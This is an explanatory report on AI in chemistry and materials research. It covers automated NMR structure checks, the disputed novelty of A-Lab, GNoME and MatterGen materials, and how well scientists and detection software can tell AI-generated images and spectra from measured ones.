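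The tool-using agent often failed because it settled on one family of molecules early and didn't reconsider. Before answering, it could check a candidate's formula, its number of rings and double bonds, its hydrogen count and its number of distinct signals. These checks can distinguish two isomers if one is more symmetrical, so they can tell para-methoxybenzaldehyde from its ortho and meta isomers, but they can't tell ortho from meta. Espejo Morales and colleagues stress that such checks show only that a structure fits the data, not that it is correct.

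Published results for later models are sparse. Anthropic's *How Claude is accelerating protein design and analytical chemistry* (August 2026) described a test of Claude Opus 5 on raw files from a contract laboratory. The model processed the proton NMR data in 23 minutes, and its hydrogen counts were within 0.08 of the laboratory's for each peak. It measured the purity as 96.4%, against the laboratory's 96.33%. It first reported that four peaks had disappeared after the addition of heavy water, then checked its work and found that only two had. The test used a single routine sample, and the task was to process measurements, not to work out an unknown structure.

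### Automated checks in use

Verification is more established in everyday use than elucidation. At the March 2026 meeting, Markus Blatter of Novartis presented a system that processes all the NMR data from the company's shared instruments and checks the proposed structures without an operator. Richard Lewis of AstraZeneca reported that infrared spectra were as good as proton NMR at distinguishing isomers, and that combining them worked better than using either alone. Neither abstract gives an error rate.

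A group at the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology has published one in detail. Huang, Tremouilhac and colleagues (2024), in *(Semi-) Automatic Review Process for Common Compound Characterization Data in Organic Synthesis*, built three kinds of check into the Chemotion notebook and repository:

- **Completeness.** The program looks for a readable data file, a structure and a written interpretation for each measurement: proton NMR, carbon NMR, mass and infrared.
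- **Consistency.** It counts the hydrogens and carbons in the written peak lists and compares them with the formula. It also searches the mass data for the expected mass, alone or with an added proton, sodium or potassium.
- **Plausibility.** It predicts the NMR peaks from the structure and marks each measured peak "accept", "warning" or "reject". A separate model looks for the expected functional groups in the infrared spectrum.

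The program combines the results into a score from −2 to 10. Huang and colleagues tried it on 110 data sets that chemists had deposited. The NMR comparison failed for 18, often because the two programs involved handled the signals differently. Of the remaining 92, 27 (29%) passed with no human help, and 45 (49%) would have passed if the program had tolerated one stray NMR peak. After curators looked at the rest, nine still seemed wrong, but seven of those were correct. The other two had the wrong isomer attached, although the mass agreed. With those two corrected, 85 (92%) passed.

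The two errors concerned tautomers, isomers that differ in the position of a hydrogen atom, so the test doesn't show how well the program would catch a misplaced methoxy group. The program also doesn't check purity, so it would miss the salt in compound 12.

An older system for carbon NMR also searches for alternative structures. *The Advantage of Automatic Peer-Reviewing of 13C-NMR Reference Data Using the CSEARCH-Protocol* describes a "robot referee" that uses some 340,000 published spectra. It compares the measured peaks with predictions for the proposed structure, looks for other structures with the same pattern of peaks, and can start a program that generates alternatives. Searching for alternatives would help with the mislabelled methoxybenzaldehyde because it could turn up the meta isomer.

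### When one model confirms another

All these checks compare a measured spectrum with a prediction. If the "measured" spectrum also comes from a model, a match shows only that the models agree. For example, a language model could write a peak list for a compound that nobody has made, and the list would match well with the peaks a prediction program calculates from the same structure. This problem gets worse as models predict spectra more accurately. Kamber found that Opus 4.7 predicted proton peaks with an average error of 0.079 parts per million, less than that of the standard programs ChemDraw and MestReNova. A list invented by such a model would pass many automated checks.

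The Jena study has a milder form of the problem. Mirza and colleagues tested whether SECS could have caught the mistakes in four natural products whose first published structures were wrong. It gave the wrong structures low scores and found the right ones. But its input was the correct formula and spectra calculated from the correct structure, free of noise and impurities, with the same settings as in its training data. This shows that the search works on ideal data, but not that SECS would have caught the errors from the original measurements.

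Tests with real spectra are stronger evidence. *DP5 without DFT* reports that a faster version of DP5 scored the corrected structure above the original in 22 of 24 published revisions. In each case, though, someone had already found the correct structure and supplied it. The program NMR-Solver generates its own candidate structures. *NMR-Solver* reports that the program corrected two structures in the literature and solved a laboratory case that manual analysis had not.

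A real spectrum is necessary but does not guarantee the right answer. In one laboratory case, NMR-Solver predicted the true product's spectrum so poorly that it ranked a wrong structure higher, because that structure's predicted spectrum was closer to the measured one. A second prediction program helps only if it makes different errors. Kamber found that every tool in the comparison predicted carbonyl carbon shifts slightly too low, so two of them could agree and both be wrong. Models trained on the same data are especially likely to share mistakes. Software that matches diffraction patterns to crystal structures can go wrong in the same way.

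A chemist can identify a methoxybenzaldehyde without prediction by buying all three isomers and measuring them alongside the sample. Nobody sells compound 12, but a two-dimensional spectrum that links hydrogens to carbons a few bonds away would distinguish it from the version with the fluorine and methoxy group swapped. In the student's compound, the methoxy group and the amide should both show links to the same ring.

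## Did an autonomous laboratory make dozens of new materials?

The A-Lab made many materials, but chemists dispute how many, and there is little evidence that any of them were new to science. At the lab, part of Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory in California, robots mix powders, bake them and measure the products by powder diffraction. Software interprets each result and picks the next recipe. *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of novel materials* (Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues, 2023) reported that the A-Lab had made 41 new compounds from a list of 58 in 17 days. The version now on Nature's website, retitled *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of inorganic materials*, reports 36 compounds and no longer describes them as new to science.

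### How the laboratory worked

The researchers chose their targets from Materials Project entries marked "theoretical", meaning they had no match in the Inorganic Crystal Structure Database (ICSD), a large collection of published structures. They kept compounds calculated to be stable or within 10 thousandths of an electronvolt (meV) per atom of stability, and dropped those with radioactive, very rare or toxic elements.

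To check for novelty, they then removed every composition that appeared in a handbook of inorganic substances or in a set of recipes that software had extracted from more than 24,000 papers. That left 432 candidates. Calculations suggested that 146 of these would not react with air, and they chose 58 whose raw materials were easy to get. Szymanski and colleagues acknowledged that the novelty check was not exhaustive. They later found earlier reports of a few targets but believed that nobody had reported making the other 52.

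For each target, a model trained on published recipes proposed up to five sets of raw materials, mostly by finding a similar known material and adapting its recipe. Another model proposed a temperature. The robots weighed the powders, mixed them with ethanol and ceramic balls, dried the slurry and baked it for four hours. They then ground the product and put it in the X-ray instrument for eight minutes. If the target made up less than half of the product by weight, the software worked out which substances had reacted with each other and suggested a different recipe.

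This worked well for CaFe2P2O9, a calcium iron phosphate. Most of the early recipes stalled at two intermediate compounds that release only 8 meV per atom when they combine into the target. The software switched to raw materials that formed a different intermediate, which releases 77 meV per atom when it reacts to form the target. A sample baked at 1,000 °C was 75% CaFe2P2O9.

### From a pattern to a claim

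Software identified the products in two stages. First, a neural network predicted which crystalline substances, or phases, were in the powder. The team trained a separate network for each target on simulated patterns of the target and of ICSD structures that shared its elements, with 200 variations of each pattern to imitate the flaws of real measurements. The target's pattern had to be simulated from its calculated structure. Calculated crystals are slightly too large, which shifts the peaks, so another model corrected the size first.

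The second stage was Rietveld refinement, the standard way to test a proposed structure against a powder pattern. It fits a calculated pattern to the measured one:

1. The analyst lists the phases that might be in the powder.
2. A program calculates the pattern that each phase should give, from the positions of its atoms.
3. The program adjusts the calculated pattern. Changing the size of the crystal's repeating unit, called the unit cell, moves the peaks. Changing the amount of a phase scales all its peaks together, and changing the grain size makes them broader or narrower.
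4. It repeats this until the difference between the two patterns stops shrinking.

A common measure of that difference is

Rwp = √[ Σ w(y_measured − y_calculated)² / Σ w(y_measured)² ]

Here y is the X-ray intensity at each angle, and w gives more weight to more precise readings. A perfect fit would give zero. The refinement also estimates how much of each phase the powder contains.

In the A-Lab, a second AI model ran the refinement. Its training rewarded it for lowering Rwp in few steps. Szymanski and colleagues trained it on eight patterns from samples of one compound, Li2MnO3, and tested it on three mixtures of two known powders. But most of the A-Lab's targets contained four or more elements, and many samples were mixtures with several by-products. When the automatic fit was poor, people took over the analysis.

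### How a poor fit can pass

Leeman, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis*, examined every compound the A-Lab had claimed. The group, led by Leslie Schoop at Princeton and Robert Palgrave at University College London, argues that no Rwp value alone can show that a structure is even roughly right.

One reason is that Rwp adds up all the disagreement, wherever it occurs. A peak that the model misses completely may raise the total no more than a slightly wrong peak shape does. The wrong shape is usually harmless, but the missing peak means the powder contains something the analyst has not identified, or the whole structure is wrong. Another reason is that a less symmetrical structure has more adjustable quantities, so it tends to fit better whether or not it is correct.

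The most serious problem arises when the analyst leaves the right phase off the list in step 1. Refinement divides the pattern among the listed phases, so the program will fit the pattern as well as it can with those. A researcher who claims a new material therefore has to show that it fits the pattern better than the known materials that could have formed from the same ingredients.

For Ba2ZrSnO6, the published fit left several peaks unexplained. Leeman and colleagues accounted for all the obvious peaks by fitting the same pattern with four known substances. In their fit, the powder was 44% BaSnO3 and 21% BaSn0.5Zr0.5O3 by weight, and the rest was unreacted raw materials, tin oxide and zirconium oxide. BaSn0.5Zr0.5O3 has the target's composition, but it was already in the ICSD.

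The critics did not have the raw data files, so they reconstructed the measurements from the published graphs, and they do not regard their own fits as definitive. This weakens their conclusions about individual samples more than it weakens their main argument, which concerns disorder.

### A known material that looks new

Magnesium oxide and nickel oxide have the same structure as table salt, with metal and oxygen atoms alternating in all three directions. The two metals can replace each other in any proportion. In such a mixture, called a solid solution, each metal position holds magnesium or nickel at random. Crystallographers call this disorder, although the positions are regular. If nickel fills a quarter of the positions, the formula is Mg0.75Ni0.25O, which can also be written Mg3NiO4.

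The Materials Project listed an ordered Mg3NiO4, in which each cube of the crystal has nickel at its corners and magnesium at the centres of its faces. The A-Lab team reported making it, after regrinding and reheating the sample by hand.

Powder diffraction can tell these two versions apart. In the ordered crystal, layers in which half the metal atoms are nickel alternate with layers in which all are magnesium. At an angle of about 21.1°, X-rays reflected from neighbouring layers are exactly out of step. Because the layers differ, the reflections don't cancel completely, and a peak remains. In the disordered crystal, a quarter of the metal atoms in every layer are nickel on average, so the reflections cancel and there is no peak.

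Leeman and colleagues found no peak there in the A-Lab's pattern. They also estimated the composition from the length of the unit cell's edge, which shrinks steadily as nickel replaces magnesium. It is 4.214 ångströms in magnesium oxide, 4.172 in nickel oxide and 4.203 in the A-Lab's sample, so

share of nickel ≈ (4.214 − 4.203) / (4.214 − 4.172) ≈ 0.26

That is almost exactly the quarter expected from the recipe. The sample was evidently a magnesium–nickel oxide with the intended composition, but chemists had studied oxides of this kind for years. Even the structure file that the A-Lab team published with the paper described the disordered crystal.

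Databases of calculated materials contain the ordered version because the usual calculations need a definite atom in every position and describe the material at absolute zero. Heat favours disorder, since there are vastly more random arrangements than ordered ones. If two metals share positions in proportions x and 1 − x, ideal random mixing lowers the free energy per metal atom by

−kT [x ln x + (1 − x) ln(1 − x)]

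where k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the absolute temperature. For a quarter nickel at 1,000 °C, this comes to about 62 meV per metal atom, or 31 meV per atom if one counts the oxygen. The ordered arrangement would have to save more energy than that to win at this temperature. Szymanski and colleagues calculated that it gained only 11 meV per atom in forming from the two separate oxides. Slow cooling or another recipe might still produce the ordered compound, and the critics do not claim that it is impossible.

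### The critics' count

The A-Lab team had classed 36 of its 2023 results as successes, in which the target supposedly made up more than half of the sample, and seven as partial successes. These 43 include two compounds that needed manual work. Among the 36, Leeman and colleagues counted four kinds of problem:

| Problem | Compounds affected |
|---|---|
| The fit is too poor to support the claim | 18 |
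| The structure used in the fit is not the predicted one | 8 |
| Nothing shows that the metals are ordered, and a disordered version was already known | 24 |
| The compound is correctly identified but already reported | 3 |

Of the 36 compounds, 35 have at least one of these problems, and some have several. Leeman and colleagues judged that the 24 compounds in the third row, two thirds of the total, were likely to be known disordered materials. By their count, the laboratory had made three of its 58 targets as predicted, a success rate of 5%, and none of the three was new.

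CaFe2P2O9 was the only one of the 43 in which they found no significant fault. It was also a good prediction, because mineralogists described it as a natural mineral, crocobelonite, in a paper published after the A-Lab team submitted its own.

### The reply and the correction

According to Leeman and colleagues, the A-Lab team soon conceded that the laboratory did not match human standards, but maintained that it was a quick way to prove that a substance can be made, so that chemists could then study it in more detail. The critics replied that the diffraction data did not prove even that the substances could be made.

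Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues formally responded in 2026 with *Author Correction*. They reported that they had re-analysed the patterns by hand and confirmed 36 of the laboratory's 40 reported successes, while the other four were inconclusive. They removed another compound, Zn2Cr3FeO8, because it had been in the training data by mistake. They also wrote that by "new" they had meant new to the prediction platform, "not necessarily new to science". Referees reviewed the re-analysis after publication. The 36 successes in the correction are not the same set as the 36 that the critics examined, which included compounds that people had finished by hand.

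| | 2023 version | Corrected version |
|---|---|---|
| Targets | 58 | 57 |
| Made by the laboratory | 41 (71%) | 36 (63%) |
| Inconclusive | none | 4 |
| Recipes that produced their target | 37% of 355 | 30% of 353 |

The explanation of "new" is hard to reconcile with the 2023 text. In that version, the team described checking each candidate's novelty against published sources and stated that, to its knowledge, 52 of the 58 targets had no earlier synthesis reports. Both concern the scientific literature, not the platform's training data.

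The re-analysis was a better test than the original one. The researchers checked whether any known phase other than the target could explain each pattern, and they report that none of the 36 patterns could be fitted satisfactorily without the target. They do not claim that the samples were pure. Because they worked from the original measurements, their fits deserve more trust than the critics' reconstructions where the two disagree about whether a phase is present.

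But the re-analysis could not support the claim of novelty, because Szymanski and colleagues count a partly disordered version of the target as a success. Under that rule, the known magnesium–nickel oxide counts as Mg3NiO4. They argue that calculations cannot represent fractions of an atom, so a database has to list these materials as ordered even when they form with disorder. Leeman and colleagues reject the rule because ordered and disordered versions of an oxide can differ in their magnetic, electrical and catalytic properties.

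The laboratory often succeeded if the disordered material counts as the target, but chemists already knew that material. If only the ordered material counts, it might be new, but the team would have to show that its product is ordered, and nobody has shown this for most of the compounds.

Szymanski and colleagues searched the literature themselves and, in the corrected supplement, list earlier reports of the same or a closely related composition for 38 of the 42 compounds in question. The 42 are the 36 confirmed compounds, the four inconclusive ones and two that people finished by hand. The exceptions are CaNi(PO3)4, KBaGdWO6, KBaPrWO6 and Mn7(P2O7)4. The critics had considered the original fits for the last three too poor to be evidence of anything. The predicted pattern of CaNi(PO3)4 is almost identical to that of Ni2(PO3)4, a known compound that contains no calcium.

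The 2023 search missed many of these reports partly because it relied on a few collections, and because a solid solution may appear in the literature under a general formula. One earlier paper on magnesium–nickel oxide describes a series, NipMg1−pO, which includes Mg3NiO4 at p = 0.25. A text search for "Mg3NiO4" would not find that paper.

The laboratory did show that robots can carry out hundreds of solid-state syntheses with little human help, and that software can learn from failed reactions. The software's revised recipes improved the yield for nine targets, six of which had zero yield at first.

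### What diffraction cannot settle

Better refinement would not have resolved every case. X-rays scatter from electrons, so elements with similar numbers of electrons look nearly alike. Sn2Sb2Pb4O13, another A-Lab target, contains tin, with 50 electrons, and antimony, with 51. The patterns calculated for its ordered and disordered versions are almost identical, so even a perfect fit would not show which one was in the sample.

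Sometimes the scan did not cover the angle where the decisive peak would appear. In MgV4Cu3O14, ordering of the magnesium and copper should produce a new peak at 9.3°, but the A-Lab's scans began at 10°.

A powder pattern is also weak evidence of composition when an element can enter a structure without moving the peaks much, so the fit for CaNi(PO3)4 does not by itself establish that calcium is in the crystal. An elemental analysis would detect the calcium, but it averages over the whole sample, so it could not distinguish calcium in the target from calcium in a by-product. Because solid products are hard to separate, chemists try to make a new material nearly pure before they claim it. By that standard, the A-Lab's threshold of 50% was unusually low.

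An electron microscope with an X-ray detector can also help by mapping the elements grain by grain. Neutrons, which scatter from atomic nuclei rather than from electrons as X-rays do, have revealed partial ordering of nickel and zinc, and of nickel and cobalt, in relatives of CaNi(PO3)4. A single crystal, if researchers can grow one, gives much more reliable evidence than a powder. A separate group determined the structure of Ba6Na2Ta2V2O17, one of the A-Lab's targets, and found that its layers stack differently from the prediction.

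### Is a predicted crystal new? GNoME

The A-Lab at least tried to make its candidates. Most predicted crystals are never made, so their novelty has to be judged without a physical sample. In late 2023, Google DeepMind announced that its GNoME system had found 2.2 million candidate structures, nearly 400,000 of which it listed as stable. The A-Lab team had used DeepMind's data to cross-check the stability of its targets.

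Cheetham and Seshadri (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence Driving Materials Discovery?*, read the first 250 entries in a public selection of about 2,000, then drew ten at random from the full list of 384,870. They wanted to know whether each predicted material was new, could plausibly be made, and might be useful.

They checked novelty by treating similar elements as one and comparing the simplified formula with known compounds. One random entry was Hf4Ir8N4NbZr11. Hafnium and zirconium are among the most similar elements in the periodic table, and niobium would probably mix with them in a metal-rich compound. Counting all three as one metal gives 4 + 1 + 11 = 16 atoms of that metal, 8 of iridium and 4 of nitrogen. Dividing by four gives Zr4Ir2N, a known compound. The predicted unit cell looked different, but it was a slightly distorted quarter of the known one.

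All ten random entries led to a structure type already in the ICSD. In nine of them, the published structure was more symmetrical than the predicted one, usually because the prediction had sorted similar atoms into separate positions. The tenth, Ga2Nb20Os8, matched a known type without this loss of symmetry, and Cheetham and Seshadri were impressed that the system could identify new compositions of that type.

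Ten is a small sample. If a quarter of the database had no known relative, a random draw of ten would still miss all of those entries about 6% of the time. A new composition with a known structure type can also be a real discovery if someone makes it and it does something useful.

Symmetry across the whole list is broader evidence of a problem. The four most common symmetry groups among the predictions account for about a third of the entries, and all four lack a centre of symmetry. In the ICSD, only one of the 24 most common groups lacks one, and it covers about 1% of structures. Artificial ordering lowers symmetry in this way. A statistical comparison like this can reveal a bias in hundreds of thousands of predictions without a chemist reading each one, but it cannot show which entries are wrong.

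Other entries are implausible or of little use. TbSmF30 has far more fluorine than its metals can bind, and the predicted crystal contains whole fluorine molecules. About 42,000 entries, or 11% of the list, contain radioactive elements such as actinium and plutonium.

### Is a synthesised crystal new? MatterGen

Microsoft's MatterGen, announced in January 2025, generates crystal structures with requested properties. To test it, Microsoft's researchers had one of its predicted materials made in the laboratory, a hard compound with the formula TaCr2O6. The product was disordered, with tantalum and chromium sharing positions, and they reported it as Ta1/3Cr2/3O2. They discussed disorder as a difficulty, and their software had compared the predictions with a reference collection of known structures.

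Juelsholt (2026), in *Continued challenges in high-throughput materials predictions*, argues that the product was essentially a known material. Chemists reported Ta1/2Cr1/2O2 in 1971 and published its structure in 1972. The two unit cells differ by 0.03% in one dimension and 0.6% in the other. The oxygen atoms seem to be in different places only because the axes were chosen differently, and a quarter turn makes the structures match. The 1972 structure was in MatterGen's reference collection.

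Juelsholt then refined Microsoft's diffraction pattern again, starting from the 1972 structure. The fit improved, and the composition came out as Ta0.43Cr0.57O2, with about 10% chromium oxide left over. Microsoft's researchers had found one third tantalum and 2% chromium oxide.

The same data gave two different compositions because of a setting for how much the atoms vibrate. Vibration weakens the peaks, and so does replacing a heavy tantalum atom with a lighter chromium one, so an error in the vibration setting can distort the estimate of how much chromium is present. Microsoft's fit set the vibration to zero, which is physically impossible. Juelsholt's fit needed a correction for the instrument, but Microsoft had not described the instrument's details, so the composition from that fit may also be wrong. Measuring the sample again on a well-described instrument would best settle the question.

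Microsoft has one good argument left, which is that nobody had reported the exact composition Ta1/3Cr2/3O2. But a solid solution has endlessly many compositions, so it is easy to name an unreported one. Juelsholt would count a new one as significant if it opened up an unexplored combination of elements or range of compositions, or if that exact composition had a valuable property. Chemists had already explored the tantalum–chromium series, and Microsoft measured a bulk modulus, or resistance to compression, of 169 gigapascals, lower than the 181 of the known Ta1/2Cr1/2O2.

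## Can anyone tell a generated image or spectrum from a measured one?

People usually can't tell by looking. In recent tests, scientists sorting real microscope images from generated ones did about as well as chance, and detection software was reliable only under narrow conditions. The disputes over the A-Lab and MatterGen were simpler in this respect, because both sides accepted that the diffraction patterns came from real powders. When the origin of an image or spectrum is in doubt, most of the useful evidence is in the instrument's files and the sample.

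### Synthetic data and fabricated data

A synthetic spectrum and a fabricated one can contain identical numbers, and differ only in whether their maker admits that they were calculated.

Bennett, in *Why are computational chemists making up their data?*, describes synthetic data as systematic and made for legitimate reasons. One reason is that measured spectra are scarce, which is why the Jena group trained SECS mostly on calculated ones. *SpecX* (2026) offers simulated spectra of several kinds, including NMR, infrared and Raman, for 1.7 million molecules, more than any laboratory could measure. Another is that the maker of a simulated spectrum knows the right answer. *Toward ultimate NMR resolution with deep learning* describes a program trained on simulated FIDs, the raw signals of NMR. The researchers had chosen every peak, so they could tell the program exactly where each one was.

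Someone who downloads a file of generated data may take it for measurements if the label has been lost, even if nobody meant to deceive. Graziani, Foncubierta and colleagues (2025) found, in *We Need Improved Data Curation and Attribution in AI for Scientific Discovery*, that two large data-sharing sites, Hugging Face and Zenodo, do not strictly enforce labels for synthetic data. They also trained a model to work out structures from infrared spectra, and its accuracy fell as they mixed more AI-generated spectra into the training data.

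Deliberate fabrication in chemistry is much older than generative AI. Bennett recalls that Bengü Sezen, a chemist at Columbia University in the 2000s, altered NMR spectra with correcting fluid, and that in 2022 a journal retracted two papers by a Japanese group over manipulated or fabricated data. AI tools reduce the skill and time that fabrication takes.

### What scientists can see

Chemists use microscope images to show the size and shape of nanoparticles. In September 2025, Nadiia Davydiuk, Quinn Besford and colleagues published an article in Nature Nanotechnology that included such images generated by ChatGPT. Some showed materials that don't exist, including "nano-cheetos", which resemble a puffed corn snack. Besford, who leads a research group in Dresden, told Chemistry World that the images "shocked" him because he could not tell them from real ones.

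The researchers then surveyed 250 scientists using six pairs of images, each made up of a real image and a generated counterpart. According to the University of Hamburg (2025), where one of the researchers works, each participant saw only one image from each pair and answered "real", "fake" or "unsure". *Data integrity in materials science in the era of AI* (Reeves-McLaren and Moth-Lund Christensen, 2025) reports that only 40–51% of the answers were correct for most pairs. For four of the six pairs, a statistical test found no significant difference in how well the scientists identified the real and the fake image.

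These results fit guessing, but because participants could also answer "unsure", guessing would not necessarily make half the answers right. If a tenth of the participants had answered "unsure" and the rest had guessed, 45% of the answers would have been right. The scientists may still have seen some difference, because the test could have missed a gap of up to about 12 percentage points if half the participants saw each version. They apparently did see a difference in the other two pairs.

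Judging images in the survey also differs from refereeing a paper. The participants saw single images, without a paper, other images of the same sample or the instrument's files. A referee who has all of these may notice that the particle sizes in one figure don't match those in another. But referees may also miss more, because they normally assume that images are real, whereas the participants knew that some were fake. The survey included no spectra and didn't measure how often researchers publish generated images.

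Later tests in biology and medicine gave similar results. In *Biomedical Research Images Manipulated by Generative AI to Alter Scientific Outcomes*, Luo, Tang and colleagues (2026) showed 24 experienced researchers 52 published images and 52 versions that an AI model had altered to reverse the apparent result. The researchers classified 50.5% of the images correctly, about what guessing would achieve, and called 38.5% of both the forgeries and the authentic images fake. Luo and colleagues had discarded failed forgeries, so the test measures what a persistent forger could achieve, not the quality of a typical generated image.

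People also seem to get worse at spotting generated images as the generators improve. *Diagnosing Diversity Collapse and Validating Mask-Conditioned Diffusion for Labeled Microtubule Microscopy* (2026) concerns openly synthetic images of protein filaments. Eleven experts looked at pairs of images, one real and one generated, and could not reliably pick the real one. Six experts had rated images from an earlier system as less realistic than real ones.

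Expertise in images may help people spot fakes more than expertise in the subject does. In tests for *GAN-Blot* (2026), image-processing engineers recognised one generator's fake western blots (a standard type of protein image in biology) more often than specialists in the field did.

### What detection software catches

Mike Rossner, a consultant on image integrity, ran the Nature Nanotechnology article through Proofig, a program that publishers use to screen manuscripts. It caught none of the generated images. When Proofig's founder, Dror Kolodkin-Gal, ran the program, it flagged one figure.

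Kolodkin-Gal told Chemistry World that the company tunes the program for a very low rate of false positives. A detector of this kind gives each image a score and flags those above a chosen threshold. Raising the threshold reduces false accusations against honest authors, but the program then misses more generated images. A low threshold sends editors many false alarms, because most submitted images, like most references, are presumably genuine. Octym's *AI-generated figures in science* (2026), published on a Proofig website, describes the result of detection as a probability that a person still has to judge.

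Proofig claims on its product page, *AI-Generated Image Detection*, that its program catches 95.41% of generated microscopy images and flags only 0.0093% of real ones, about 19 of the 200,000 tested. At that detection rate, the program should have caught nearly all of the ten or so generated images in the article. The page may describe a later version, or the company's test images may have been easier to recognise. A detector's success depends heavily on whether its training included images from the same generator.

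*SciFigDetect* (Hu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reports how well detectors can tell generated scientific figures from real ones, using about 73,000 real figures from papers and 151,000 generated ones. The researchers first tested nine existing detectors without further training. The best caught 15% of the generated figures, and five caught less than 3%. The detectors labelled almost everything as real, so they rarely flagged real figures as generated. The researchers then trained the detectors on figures from one image generator and tested them on figures from two, Google's Nano Banana Pro and OpenAI's GPT-image-1.5. The table gives the average share of generated figures that the detectors caught.

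| Trained on figures from | Caught, Nano Banana Pro | Caught, GPT-image-1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Nano Banana Pro | 83% | 49% |
| GPT-image-1.5 | 26% | 88% |

Training on images from both generators raised the best detector's overall accuracy to 96%, but accuracy fell to about 72% after light JPEG compression, the kind that occurs when someone saves an image again. A journal's software has to handle compressed images and images from generators newer than its training data.

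Another test shows that accuracy alone can be misleading. *AEGIS* (Zhang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) used 25 image generators to forge images from biomedical papers. AIDE, the most accurate specialised detector, separated real from forged images with 79.5% accuracy, but its macro-F1, a score averaged over the two classes, was only 45%. If four fifths of the images belonged to one class, a program that gave the same verdict on every image would get a macro-F1 of about 44%. AIDE was therefore almost useless for this task. Another detector, DDA, had a lower accuracy of 74% but a much better macro-F1 of 67%. In a harder version of the task, which also asked whether all or part of an image was forged, people were right 44% of the time and the best general-purpose AI model 66%.

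Public web tools do no better. Luo and colleagues tested three. The best gave a forgery a higher suspicion score than an authentic image in 79% of random pairings, and the worst did so in 49%, where chance would give 50%. In *AI detectors are poor western blot classifiers*, Gosselin (2025) tested three free tools on 48 generated and 48 authentic blots. One of them, Is It AI?, caught 46 of the generated blots but also flagged 22 of the authentic ones, while Hive Moderation caught only 9 of the generated blots. None of these four studies tested Proofig or its competitor Imagetwin, so Rossner's trial is still almost the only independent evidence on the tools publishers use.

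There is even less evidence for chemical spectra. Graziani and colleagues trained a program to distinguish measured infrared spectra from ones generated by a small neural network. Its accuracy, averaged over the two kinds, was 85.5%. They consider this a likely upper limit because the program had enough labelled examples from the same generator it was tested on. They also expect the task to get harder as generators improve.

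### Checks based on physics

A measured image or spectrum has to obey physical laws and carry traces of the instrument that recorded it, so a reader can check for both instead of relying on appearance alone.

In a proton NMR spectrum, the width of each peak depends on how quickly those hydrogen nuclei settle after the radio pulse and on how even the magnetic field is. Isolated peaks from different parts of a molecule therefore rarely have exactly the same width. If all the peaks in a spectrum do, a chemist could reasonably suspect that it was calculated rather than measured. The noise can also help, because in a measured spectrum it comes from the receiver and its texture depends on the instrument's settings.

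A measured spectrum should also show small peaks caused by carbon-13. About 1.1% of carbon atoms are carbon-13, which splits the signal of an attached hydrogen in two, so every strong peak from a hydrogen on carbon has a pair of faint companions, each about 0.55% of its size. If the noise is low enough to show them and they are missing, there may still be an innocent explanation. The chemist may have used a measurement that suppresses them, or the receiver settings may have lost them. A picture in the supporting information can't settle this, but the raw data file often can, because it includes the settings.

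For materials that absorb light, such as those in solar cells, there is an exact rule. A material's absorption, κ, and its refractive index, n, which describes how much it slows light down, are not independent. The Kramers–Kronig relations connect them:

n(ω) − 1 = (2/π) ∫ ω′κ(ω′) / (ω′² − ω²) dω′

Here ω is the frequency at which the refractive index is calculated, and the integral adds up the absorption at all frequencies ω′, with the singular point at ω′ = ω handled symmetrically. The relation holds because a material cannot respond to light before the light arrives.

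Suppose a paper reports that a treatment gives a material a new absorption band at 3 electronvolts, 0.3 electronvolts wide, with a κ of 0.5. According to the formula, the new band must raise the refractive index at very low frequencies by about (2/π) × 0.5 × 0.3/3 ≈ 0.03, which is easy to measure. If the paper shows the same refractive index before and after the treatment, and nothing else about the absorption has changed, at least one of the curves is wrong. The related f-sum rule limits the total absorption according to the number of electrons in the material.

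Reeves-McLaren and Moth-Lund Christensen note that researchers often skip these checks, and that a violation may come from a measurement error or an incomplete spectrum rather than manipulation. Spectra are incomplete because the integral covers all frequencies and instruments measure only some of them.

Simple arithmetic can also expose an impossible measurement. *AI-Powered Data Analysis Uncovers Issues in Scientific Publications* (Freie Universität Berlin, 2025) describes how the chemist Christmann used an AI-based tool to check accurate masses in some 3,000 supporting information files from the journal Organic Letters. Only about 40% of the files were free of errors. Some authors had miscalculated the expected mass and then reported a measurement that agreed with the wrong number.

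Compound 12 shows why a measured mass that matches a miscalculated one is suspicious. Its expected mass is 318.1500. If the student had miscalculated it as 318.1400 and reported finding 318.1403, the two values would agree closely, but a working instrument would have shown a value about 31 parts per million higher than the student's calculation. Christmann said such cases raise the question of whether some measurements were fabricated. They could also be copying mistakes, and nothing links them to AI.

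Physical checks work best against data that somebody drew or altered without regard for the underlying laws. Data calculated from the right equations will satisfy those equations automatically. *Realistic quantum device data synthesized by consumer AI* (Frolov and Kravchenko, 2026) showed that ChatGPT could produce convincing numerical data for well-known physics experiments, including noise like that of a common laboratory instrument. It needed no specialised training data because the theory is in textbooks. The model sometimes left out effects that real devices show, so a specialist might catch the fake. The theory of NMR is just as well known, so AI may be able to produce convincing NMR spectra in the same way.

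### Files, repositories and repeated experiments

Most proposed remedies therefore focus on where the data came from. Besford's group wants papers to include the instruments' raw files. Reeves-McLaren (2026), in *Raw Data as the Verification Layer*, explains why these are harder to fake than a figure. A powder pattern exported as two columns of numbers contains little for a reader to check. The diffractometer's original file also records the voltage, detector, scan settings and measurement time. At a large X-ray or neutron facility, these details must agree with one another and with the state of the instrument on that date, which outsiders rarely know.

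Sharing raw data makes fabrication harder but not impossible. Researchers can already simulate the raw NMR signal, as they did for an honest purpose when training the NMR program on simulated FIDs. Frolov and Kravchenko accept that a few files are easy to imitate, so they recommend sharing large volumes of data. An experiment on one device may take months and produce thousands of files that all have to agree. In their tests of versions up to GPT-5.4, ChatGPT lost track of its own changes over a long series, though later models may do better. This safeguard is weaker for an ordinary organic compound, because its whole record may be four or five files.

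The University of Hamburg notes that many raw files open only in software licensed to the instrument, so Davydiuk, Besford and colleagues call for programs that can read every format. They also propose a standard layout, with a folder for each paper and a subfolder for each figure, so that a checker can find the right file quickly.

Honest chemists also lose files, so treating every missing file as a sign of fraud would condemn a good deal of sound chemistry. In *Sequence-Controlled Synthesis of Heteroaryl-Substituted Decahydroacridine-1,8-diones*, a 2026 paper on old work, the chemist stated that the original printouts, raw data and samples for five compounds could not be found after about two decades, and that no missing spectrum had been simulated.

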